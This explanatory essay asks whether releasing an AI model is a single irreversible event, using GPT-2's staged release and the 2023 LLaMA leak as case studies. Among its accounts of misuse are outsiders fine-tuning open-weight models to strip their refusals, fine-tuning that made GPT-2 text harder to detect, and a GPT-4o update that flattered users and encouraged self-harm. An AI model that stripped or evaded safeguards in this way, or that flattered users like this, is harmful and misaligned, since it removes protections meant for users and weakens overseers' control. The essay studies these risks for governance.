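# Is the release of an AI model a single irreversible event? Evidence from staged access, leaks, distillation and derivative models

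## What it would mean for a model's spread to have one irreversible moment

The release of an AI model is the process by which its developer lets people outside the company use, study or copy it. Developers have released models through a chat window, through a paid connection for programmers, to a list of approved researchers, or as a file that anyone may download. In debates about AI governance, many writers treat publishing that file as the one step nobody can take back. On this view, a powerful model spreads on a particular day, in public, and the developer can change course only before then.

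Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that "open release of model weights is irreversible". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) accepts that access comes in many degrees but still places its "critical boundary" at the point where the weights become public.

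Besides irreversibility, the idea of a single moment implies that there is one date, that everyone can see it, and that it is the date that matters for what happens in the world. These claims are separate, and some could be true of a given model without the others.

### The file and what people can do with it

A model's weights are the numbers that store what it learned in training. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer publishes the training data and code.

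The usual alternative is API access. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's program send a request to the developer's servers and receive the model's answer, while the weights stay on those servers. The developer can monitor the requests, limit them or cut the customer off. It can also add safeguards, meaning refusal training, filters and monitoring intended to prevent harmful use.

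Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. It costs far less than the original training and can adapt a model to medical note-taking or remove its refusals. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, usually with some loss of quality. The memory needed for the weights, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Anyone who changes a model in either way creates a derivative model, which they can publish in turn.

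Distillation means collecting a model's answers to many prompts and training a different model to produce similar ones. This doesn't require access to the weights, so some of the first model's abilities can appear in other models even if its weights never leak.

### Why the claim holds for copies

The argument for irreversibility is that a developer loses control over a copy of its model once someone else downloads it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do when it hosts its own model: monitor usage, set rate limits, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. The new holder can fine-tune that copy, combine it with other models, build it into an agent with access to tools and pass the result on, and the developer may never find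 out.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. After outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not restore an earlier version on their machines.

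The claim is right about copies, but publishing a model is not itself irreversible. If a developer took the file down before anyone downloaded it, nothing irreversible would have happened. For a popular model, the time before the first download is probably too short to matter. Takedowns can still have an effect after copies have spread. Bengio and colleagues judge that removal from the big hosting platforms is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, although motivated people can still find a copy that somebody stored or rehosted. Whether that counts as a partial reversal depends on the harm. A takedown may prevent a good deal of a harm that requires thousands of casual users, but it prevents very little of one that requires only a single determined group.

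Hosting isn't fully reversible either. A developer can end a customer's access immediately, but it cannot recall the answers the customer has already saved.

### The levels between closed and open

The labels "open" and "closed" are too coarse to describe most real releases. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts five years of published systems into six levels of access, based on how their developers first released them. The 2026 safety report has its own version with seven levels.

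| Level in Solaiman | What outsiders get | Example | Nearest level in Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No access, and sometimes no news that the model exists | Gopher (DeepMind) | Fully closed (Flamingo) |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens in planned steps | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | None |
| Hosted | Prompts and answers through the developer's app or site | Midjourney | Hosted access (Midjourney v7) |
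| Cloud-based or API | Requests from their own programs | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | API access to the model (Claude 4); API access to fine-tuning (GPT-5) |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | OPT-175B (Meta) | Open-weight (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM (BigScience) | All components with use restrictions (BLOOM); all components without restrictions |

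The later version has no level for staged release, which seems better because staged release is a way of moving through the levels. The developer widens access in planned steps and reviews the results between them. Solaiman noted that GPT-2, the example of a staged release, might count as downloadable by 2023. The 2026 list also separates fine-tuning through an API from ordinary API use, which is useful because customers can weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, even without access to the weights.

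The steps between these levels are not equally reversible. A developer can move a model from API access back to fully closed, though doing so would anger customers. It cannot move a model from downloadable back to API access. This is the gradient's strongest support for the single-moment picture, because only one step, however many there are, takes the copy out of the developer's control.

That step does not have to happen on the day of the announcement. Some developers gate their downloads, giving the weights only to approved people. Solaiman considers gating an unreliable technical barrier because researchers share things within their circles and the developer cannot fully monitor them. A gated download may therefore put the weights beyond the developer's control before anyone declares the model open. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers for open-weight release, in which a model is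 released more openly as it is shown to be safe. Such tiers can improve the decision to publish, but they cannot restore control over copies that have already gone out.

### Available is not the same as usable

Two years after the gradient was proposed, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argued in *Beyond Release* that the discussion should not have stopped at release, which determines only whether a model is available. Whether a given person can do anything with the model also depends on three variables they call resourcing, technical usability and utility.

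Resourcing means hardware and money. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 405 gigabytes at 8 bits. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running the 8-bit version locally took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 excluding the server. They put the 16-bit version at $300,000 or more. Hardly anyone could therefore run the model at home in early 2025, though anyone could download it.

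Technical usability covers interfaces, APIs, software libraries and the skill to use them. It can make up for missing hardware. For example, people who couldn't run Llama 3.1 405B themselves could use it through other companies, which hosted it and sold access at $5 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $16 per million of output. Utility is whether the model does what the person needs. Llama 3.1's documentation listed eight languages but not Vietnamese, while the documentation for DeepSeek v3, another open-weight model of the time, did include it.

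Solaiman's 2025 talk, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, contrasted Llama's hardware problem with the ease of using ChatGPT. ChatGPT's weights are private, yet people with no technical background use it easily, including the man who used it to help plan the Cybertruck explosion outside a Trump hotel on 1 January 2025. A closed model can therefore be usable by almost anyone while an open one runs on only a few hundred servers.

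A model is published on one date but becomes usable to different people at different times, often because a hosting company adds it to its list, somebody posts a quantized version, or somebody else writes an installer. Some of these steps are quick and easy, but they are still a sequence of events, and most of the people involved don't work for the developer.

### Three ways in which release can be gradual

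People who say that AI spreads gradually may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

People who call release gradual may mean that access widens in steps. A developer opens an app, then an API, then a download, and studies what happens in between. There can still be a single irreversible moment, since the download can be the only step that can't be undone. Stepwise access is evidence against such a moment only if something had already escaped at an earlier step, such as a large stock of answers that a competitor could use for distillation.

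They may mean that abilities spread by several routes. A rival can distil a model, steal or leak its weights, or reach the same level independently. If that happens, the irreversible change is that several parties have the ability, and the original developer may publish its weights late in this process or never. This spread also changes the marginal risk of a release, which is the extra risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. This sense weakens the idea of a single irreversible moment the most, because the ability no longer depends on one particular file.

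Or they may mean that effects build up after the weights are out. In one mechanism that Tse and colleagues describe, a professional team strips the safeguards from a large model and publishes the derivative. Ordinary users, most of whom lack the skill or computing power to do this themselves, can then download a model that never refuses. For those users the safeguards disappear on the day of the second release, which the original developer did not choose and may not have noticed. Tse and colleagues and the 2026 safety report also raise the concern that small additions of risk from successive models can add up to a large one, even when each release looked acceptable by itself. Publication can still be irreversible on day one, but someone who watches only that day will misjudge when the harm or the benefit comes.

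A model's spread can be gradual in one of these ways and abrupt in the others. For example, weights published all at once may take years to have their main effect. A model may also be released in careful stages and still have a single download that makes its spread irreversible, if it has no other way to spread.

### Four questions for each case

One can keep these things apart in an actual case by asking what became irreversible, when it did, who could see it, and when practical effects followed. The same questions apply to the opposite worry, that a few actors will gain power over AI that nobody can take from them. People tend to picture this happening slowly.

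The irreversible change could be the loss of control over copies of a file, the spread of an ability to several companies' models, or public knowledge of a technique. It may happen at more than one moment. Who could see it matters because publication is usually public, but what happens afterward usually isn't. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a company hosting open-weight models knows which ones its customers run, but the original developer does not by default see how anyone uses them, and models on private machines are the hardest to monitor. People debating release most often skip the question of effects, perhaps because it takes the longest to answer.

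GLM-5.3, a language model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, seems at first to have had a single irreversible moment. Z.ai presented it on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that selected security partners would get it first, in controlled environments, and that Z.ai conceded it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. Broader access through an API followed, and on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the weights went up on Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models. The loss of control over copies became irreversible on that date, in public view.

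Some of the effects came before that date. On 14 August, Z.ai was already announcing that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity. For many would-be users, the effects had to come later, if at all, because the model needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to KIberblick, far more than a home computer has. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the model's size as 753 billion weights. If the whole model has to fit in that memory, each weight gets about 2.3 bits, so even the minimum assumes severe quantization.

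It is also not entirely clear what the 28 August release made irreversible. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that every gain came from later training. GLM-5.2, which was already open-weight, scored 24.4 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks from real vulnerabilities. Further training took GLM-5.3 to 54.4 percent. Z.ai had therefore given up control of the raw material when it released GLM-5.2, and an outsider could in principle have made something similar from it before 28 August, though few could have done so in practice. The training required more simulated working environments than Z.ai's own developers could build, so the company used AI agents to build them.

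## GPT-2 in 2019: a release in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening line, GPT-2 could often continue with a page or more of plausible prose, which no earlier model had done as well. The model came in four sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion weights, and OpenAI published them one at a time over nine months, starting with the smallest. This schedule makes GPT-2 a likely place to find evidence that a release can be gradual.

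OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained why the company released only the smallest GPT-2 model and the code for generating text with it, and withheld the larger models, the training code and the data. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. OpenAI had not yet set a release schedule, but it promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It first called this a "staged release" in an update in May.

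The sizes below come from OpenAI's later documents. The February announcement gave slightly lower numbers for the three smaller models.

| 2019 | Weights published | Published alongside | Comparable models from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Paper, text-generation code | Weaker at writing |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a basic detector | Within reach of many groups, in OpenAI's judgement |
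| August | 774 million | Report, template contract for sharing models | More than five replications, none public at full size |
| November | 1.5 billion | Better detector, updated report | Three public models of about the same size |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the intervals between releases were meant to give OpenAI time to weigh risks and benefits at each size and to use what it learned from smaller models in deciding about larger ones. They were also meant to give researchers time to work on defences and the public time to become more suspicious of what it read.

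OpenAI staged the release by user group as well as by model size, giving four outside research groups early access to the larger models. Under the contract, the groups could not pass the model on or use it commercially. They had to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

### What OpenAI learned between the steps

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested how credible people found GPT-2's news stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and other stray text, and nobody picked the best stories by hand. About 200 people per model each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Their ratings, combined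 into a score out of 10, averaged 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

OpenAI became more inclined to release the largest model because it scored only 0.19 points higher than the second-largest. The difference was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more respondents. The largest model's best stories also did somewhat better, with 19 people giving them full marks on every question, compared with 14 for the second-largest model's.

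But about three quarters of the measured rise in credibility came between the 355-million and 774-million models, and OpenAI published the 774-million model in August, two months before the Cornell write-up of these numbers. At the time, OpenAI had only an earlier Cornell result to go on. In one group, 72 percent of people had found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles, although a person had chosen among the samples in that experiment. OpenAI wrote in the post releasing the 774-million model that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

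Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism tested whether an extremist group could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. They fine-tuned separate copies on texts from four ideologies: white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, anarchism and Marxism-Leninism. They gave each copy the same prompt, about the greatest danger facing the world, and compared roughly 50 outputs from each with the source texts. The outputs mostly kept to the vocabulary and positions of their sources, although the white-supremacist copy once attacked Christianity for several lines. The experiment showed that the fine-tuning works, but the researchers did not test whether the text would persuade or recruit anyone.

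Text written by GPT-2 turned out to be hard to detect reliably. In August, OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would have to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. The one it published in November caught about 95 percent of the largest model's text, which isn't enough. Suppose a website uses it to check a million posts, 10,000 of them written by GPT-2, and it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the human posts. It would flag 9,500 GPT-2 posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human. If both error rates were 0.1 percent, about one in eleven flagged posts would be human.

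OpenAI therefore wanted people to use the detector together with metadata and human judgement, and acknowledged that publishing it would help anyone trying to evade it. In a small sample, the Middlebury team found that fine-tuning GPT-2 made its text much harder for another group's detector to catch, but that the detector almost never mistook human writing for a machine's. Even a few flags on one account would then justify suspicion.

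OpenAI's staff also watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. They found people discussing misuse, though less by mid-May, and found no working code or actual misuse. The people discussing it showed little technical understanding, and Solaiman and colleagues attributed their interest to press coverage of the February announcement. Solaiman and colleagues also admitted that such monitoring is weak against states and sophisticated criminals, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. The monitoring is decent evidence that amateurs were doing little harm with the smaller models, but hardly evidence about anyone else.

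### Other people's copies

A delay achieves little if somebody else publishes an equivalent model in the meantime. In late May, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a model much like GPT-2 but trained on news articles so that it could generate fake ones, along with a detector for them. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis based on interviews with people involved, reports that the team partly followed OpenAI's approach. The team kept its largest generator off the internet but sent it to researchers who asked by email, after little more than a web search for their names. It also published its training code, which OpenAI had not done. Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead author, thought withholding was the bigger danger because researchers could not prepare defences against a model they could not study.

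In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he said he would publish it on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. He had spent about 200 hours on the project, mostly using free computing from Google. OpenAI's head of policy, Jack Clark, talked to him about disinformation but did not change his mind. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI, later persuaded him with a different argument. The researcher thought that releasing GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that before far more powerful systems arrived, AI labs needed a norm of letting one another be cautious, and Leahy did not want to be the person who broke it.

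Leahy's copy was not very good. On a test of predicting Wikipedia text, where lower is better, OpenAI's model scored 18.67 and his scored 43.79, according to Leahy's *Addendum* (2019). He doubted that it wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2. He still held it back, partly because someone could have used it as a shortcut to a better model.

On 20 August, OpenAI noted that nobody had yet publicly released a language model as large as the full GPT-2. Two days later, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, published the weights of a model that size, with 1.5 billion parameters, which two master's students at Brown University had trained with no previous experience in language modelling. They estimated that a training run cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. Shevlane notes that the copy's results fell between those of OpenAI's two largest models on most tests. The students had built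 it by modifying Grover's code, so Grover's release, though meant to be cautious, had made this one easier.

In September, the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that users could steer towards a chosen style, such as posts from a conspiracy-theory forum. This removed one of the reassurances critics had offered about GPT-2, that it was too hard to control to be useful for misuse. Grover's team then released its largest model, arguing that the release made little difference now that other models were out.

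Several companies did wait. Hugging Face said it would not publish a bigger model until OpenAI did, and the Israeli company AI21 followed OpenAI's schedule even though it thought OpenAI was overestimating the risk. The chipmaker Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion weights and published only the code. Shevlane attributes much of this to companies' worry about bad press and their power to overrule their researchers, a constraint that students and university labs don't have.

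He also found that Google's cloud programme had supplied computing for Leahy, the Brown students, Grover and CTRL, and he suspects that Google wanted to show off its chips to compete with Nvidia. A delay that relies on other people holding back therefore also relies on the companies that supply their computing.

OpenAI's caution probably sped up some of the copying. The Brown students had originally wanted to study GPT-2 but did not get access. Zellers's group began building Grover after concluding that the access OpenAI offered was too limited for their research.

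### Hype, closed science or a rehearsal

Many researchers thought that OpenAI was simply advertising. One mocked the idea that an improvement of 0.8 points on a standard test had suddenly made language models dangerous. The figure was correct, as OpenAI reported lowering the record on WikiText-103, another test of predicting Wikipedia text, from 18.3 to 17.48. But OpenAI was worried about long passages that people would believe, and the test is a weak measure of a model's ability to write those. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), which the teaching and research group fast.ai published a day after the announcement, identified scale as the real issue. OpenAI was claiming that a larger model might do significant harm before the wider community had time to consider it, though even OpenAI was not confident of this.

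Others objected that this was closed science, and some complained that journalists had tried the model before other researchers could. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* said that staged release delays a model's benefits and makes it harder for independent researchers to evaluate the model, since they don't fully have it. As an example of a delayed benefit, it cited a doctor at Imperial College London who, after GPT-2's release, took only 24 hours to adapt it to write scientific abstracts. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing that access if they published unflattering results.

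The length of the wait was also in dispute. Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, told Shevlane and Dafoe for *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that people who find software flaws often delay publication by only about a month. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because a software company can use that month to write a patch, while there is no similar fix for the public's readiness to believe a news story.

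The most developed case against restraint came from Salesforce. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019), in *Pretrained AI Models*, pointed out that users quickly adapt a model to purposes its makers did not plan. A programmer had already turned a smaller version of GPT-2 into Deep TabNine, a code-completion tool. They concluded that self-regulation by model producers was inadequate. They are right that users find new uses, but it does not follow that producers should publish everything. Shevlane notes that Salesforce was also arguing that researchers cannot be expected to restrain themselves, which suited a company about to release its own model, CTRL.

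*How to Share Dangerous AI* (2019), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defended OpenAI's decision. It acknowledged that many researchers were annoyed but argued that powerful models needed some kind of gatekeeping, which staged release might provide. OpenAI's motive was partly symbolic. A senior employee told Shevlane that if publication norms did not begin to change while the stakes were low, the field would not be ready to change them when it mattered.

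Defending the staged release as a rehearsal is much better than claiming that GPT-2 was dangerous, because the defence holds even though GPT-2 turned out not to be. But OpenAI had mostly explained the decision to the public by describing the harm GPT-2 might do, so people who mistook the rehearsal for a real warning had some reason to discount the next one.

Clark later became more wary. Willison (2024), in *3rd June 2024*, quotes him warning against using imagined future risks "to justify policy actions in the present". Clark was particularly concerned that governments rarely give back powers once they have them. He still supported the recommendation, made with GPT-2 in 2019, that governments should monitor AI more systematically. Monitoring is easier to undo than a licensing power would be, and it would have helped show how many others had the same ability, which was what OpenAI could see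 least well in 2019.

### What the steps made irreversible

Each of the four steps was irreversible once people had downloaded the files. Staging delayed the largest release until November, after three smaller ones, and until then OpenAI could still decide not to go ahead with it. In August it said that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model, could change its plans for the last step. Neither did, so the case doesn't show how serious the evidence would have had to be to stop the release.

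OpenAI's February paper also showed other researchers that scaling up a familiar method produced much better writing. OpenAI could not take that knowledge back, whatever size of model it released. Leahy told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had released was about 80 percent of what he needed. Solaiman and colleagues conceded in the final report that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released the small version, and motivated people could replicate the rest.

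The public could see when OpenAI released each model, but mostly not which other groups had built similar ones. By August, OpenAI knew from private conversations that more than five groups had replicated GPT-2, and it reported that it could rarely find out how far other groups had got. Someone following only the public releases would have seen an orderly progression from small models to large ones, while an unknown number of labs already had something close to the final model.

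The practical effects did not closely follow the release schedule either. Deep TabNine was in use by July, months before the largest model came out. One lasting effect came from OpenAI never releasing its training data in full. The Brown students had to build a substitute, OpenWebText, which people were still downloading almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

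### Whether the wait changed anything

A delay ends when the developer publishes the model or someone else publishes a comparable one, whichever comes first. For the full-size GPT-2, that was arguably 22 August, about six months after the announcement and eleven weeks before OpenAI released it. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that it kept malicious actors from getting a comparable model for four to seven months. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that others had already released larger models and said it had continued with its plan so that the community would have a complete test case.

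Those months probably did not prevent much harm. GPT-2 was a weak model. OpenAI needed several attempts to get a good sample, and many people in the Cornell survey complained that they could not follow the logic of the story. The 774-million-parameter model, almost as credible as the largest, was public from August, and OpenAI had seen no misuse of it by November. Ten or eleven weeks of watching forums is thin evidence, but if the full model had been a serious danger, the second-largest would probably have caused some visible trouble. The more likely explanation for the lack of observed misuse is that the text was not yet good enough to be worth the effort.

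The wait had some effect on other labs. In early 2020, Google withheld a chatbot model with 2.6 billion parameters while it studied the risks, and Microsoft did not share the weights of a model with 17 billion. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that Microsoft held back because it was concerned about the risks of generated text. It is hard to tell caution from fear of bad publicity here, but either would slow the spread of weights. Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 report, wrote in 2023 that some people still recommended staged release, though it had been controversial.

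The general case for staging a release by model size depends on the smaller models being informative about the larger ones. GPT-2 gives this only modest support. The Cornell survey and the work on detection tested the largest model directly, so OpenAI could have learned most of what it learned without publishing any of the smaller ones. Publishing them did show how strangers would use them, which OpenAI could not have learned from a contract with four partners. This is useful, particularly when the developer can't guess the uses in advance. But the developer gets the information only by giving up control of a smaller model, and if most of the danger is already present at that size, the information comes too late to prevent it.

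The other requirement is that outsiders take longer to copy the next size than the developer takes to study it. This was hard for OpenAI to meet because GPT-2 was cheap to copy from the start. Many organisations could afford the Brown students' $50,000, and Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for less than $10,000. The cost then kept falling. *28th May 2024* (Willison, 2024) describes code by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20. By Shevlane's account, GPT-3 needed roughly ten times as much computing as GPT-2, too much for students with borrowed credits. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API instead of repeating the four steps.

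## LLaMA in 2023: a leak and what was built on it

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. In Meta's own tests, the 13-billion-weight model beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on most benchmarks. OpenAI had kept GPT-3 on its own servers, but Meta sent LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted the files where anyone could download them.

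### From an application form to a torrent

Meta had promised to decide case by case on applications for access from academics, industrial labs, and people in government and civil society, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* (2023). On 3 March, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a torrent of the weights, though Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* (2023) dates the post to the evening before, Indian time. Downloaders of a torrent pass pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Somebody then proposed adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, supposedly to save bandwidth.

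Meta would not say whether the files were real and conceded only that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the files with the official ones and found that they matched, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023).

The leaker had mistakenly included in the torrent the personal download link that Meta had sent them, and the link still worked. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who publishes as shawwn, found it and announced it on Twitter. Meta disabled the link about two hours later. In an interview that shawwn (2023) posted in full, Presser recalled spending 90 minutes copying the files to a storage service that charges nothing for downloads. Presser assumed that thousands of people then got LLaMA that way, but nobody has an actual count.

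Meta began sending takedown requests on 6 March, and Hugging Face removed the copies it hosted. On 20 March, Meta asked GitHub to remove Presser's project. GitHub removed it along with other users' copies, 403 projects in all, according to the published record of Meta's notice (2023). The project contained a short script for downloading the weights from somewhere else. People who lost the script could still get the same files by torrent, which Presser had estimated took about six hours instead of under two.

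Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the leak left Meta in "the worst place of all" (*Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, 2023). Law-abiding people still had to apply for access, while malicious ones could simply take the model. On the Monday after the leak, Meta told Reuters that it would keep releasing models to approved researchers (Nellis, *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims*, 2023).

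On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley argued in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread widely and seemed to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk (U.S. Senate letter, 2023). They also acknowledged that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field. On 18 July, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, free for research and most commercial uses. Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) reported more than 150,000 download requests in the first week.

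### How many people already had the weights

The leak mattered less if many people already had LLaMA with Meta's permission. Meta has published only the number of access requests, which it put at more than 100,000 in the Llama 2 announcement (Meta, 2023). That figure covers almost five months, most of them after the leak. The senators asked how many requests Meta had approved, but there seems to be no public answer.

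Several parties outside Meta certainly had the weights. Stanford University had them under the research licence, according to VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* (2023). Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, said that the copy behind BasedGPT, a chatbot that people prompted into producing hate speech, was also held under that licence. In that case, which DeepLearning.AI's *Runaway LLaMA* (2023) describes, some of the earliest misuse apparently didn't depend on the leak. Presser believed that the leaker was also an approved applicant, because the link in the torrent was one that Meta sent out after approval.

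Meta described its process as selective, but if it approved even one request in a hundred, it would have sent the weights to 1,000 people. Suppose each recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a model, independently of the others. With four recipients, the number of outside groups that got GPT-2 early, the chance of at least one leak is about 0.4 percent. With 1,000 recipients, it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 percent. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, and only a fraction of the eventual recipients can have had LLaMA by 3 March. Still, a developer that gives a file to hundreds of strangers should expect to lose control of it, even if nearly all are trustworthy.

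The senators asked whether Meta had considered offering LLaMA through an API, or letting researchers run it in a restricted environment on Meta's own machines. Either would have made this kind of leak much less likely, but would also have made LLaMA less useful for research into how such models work, which was Meta's stated reason for sharing it.

Stella Biderman, who directs the non-profit AI lab EleutherAI, worried that the leak would damage trust between companies and academics and make future releases harder. Meta instead made Llama 2 easier to access. But Joelle Pineau, then managing director of Meta's AI research, told MIT Technology Review (2023) that although openness was right for the moment, she did not know if it would still be the strategy in five years.

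### Why the leaked files disappointed people

For the first few days, many people who got LLaMA running thought it was bad. Presser found that much of the problem was Meta's sample code. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and separate code uses those probabilities to choose one. Meta's code didn't penalize repetition, so the output kept returning to the same phrase. Presser added a penalty, changed some other settings and shared the revised code by 7 March. He now thought LLaMA was very close to GPT-3, though he was judging mostly by what it wrote about *Star Trek*.

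LLaMA also continued whatever text it was given rather than responding as a chatbot would. Presser explained that a user who wanted to learn about relativity had to type "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" and let the model finish the sentence. A plain question might produce an answer or a list of further questions. ChatGPT could hold a conversation because OpenAI had trained it further to follow instructions, which Meta had not done with the LLaMA models it shared.

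Biderman called hardware the "number one constraint", since most people did not own machines that could run the largest model.

### Fitting the model into a laptop

Meta distributed LLaMA at 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight. The 65-billion-parameter model therefore needs 65 × 2 = 130 gigabytes, or 32.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight.

| Weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
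| 7 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 13 billion | 26 GB | 13 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 33 billion | 66 GB | 33 GB | 16.5 GB |
| 65 billion | 130 GB | 65 GB | 32.5 GB |

The size of the leaked files supports this calculation. The four models have about 118 billion weights in total, which should take up 236 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and Presser's download was 235 gigabytes.

At 16 bits per weight, the largest model is too big for a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor with up to 80 gigabytes of memory, and Presser noted that people usually ran it on eight. By 5 March, one user had it running at 8 bits on a single A100, rented for $1.50 an hour. Analytics India Magazine reported that the smallest model at first needed close to 30 gigabytes, about what 7 billion weights take at 32 bits each. Researchers soon got it running on a single RTX 3060, a gaming graphics card.

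On 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on an ordinary processor with no graphics card. He had been working on the underlying library since September 2022 and had already used it for a speech-recognition model, so much of the tool existed before LLaMA did.

llama.cpp made the model small enough by quantizing it to 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, far too few for billions of varied weights if they all share one scale. The program therefore divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. Take a block that contains the weights −0.70, 0.12 and 0.31. With a step of 0.1, the program stores them as −7, 1 and 3, and when it runs the model it multiplies them by the step to get −0.7, 0.1 and 0.3. The results are slightly wrong, but the loss of precision did surprisingly little damage to the text, as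 AI Scholar noted in 2023.

The figures in the table are minimums, because the scales also take up space and a running model needs working memory. Willison (2023) quotes a test in which a 13-billion-parameter model at 4 bits used 7.5 gigabytes, compared with a minimum of 6.5.

By 14 March, somebody had the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA running on a Pixel 5, a phone from 2020, at one second per token, or roughly one word a second. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (2023) recorded this as part of a few days of very fast progress. The 65-billion-parameter version still needed an expensive computer.

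### Teaching it to answer

Presser told The Verge on 6 March that somebody would probably turn LLaMA into something like ChatGPT within two years. A Stanford team published a rough version a week later.

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started with 175 human-written pairs of instructions and good responses. They gave samples of these to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and had it write new instructions and answer them. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the resulting 52,000 examples for three hours. This distillation replaced the slow and expensive work of paying people to write examples.

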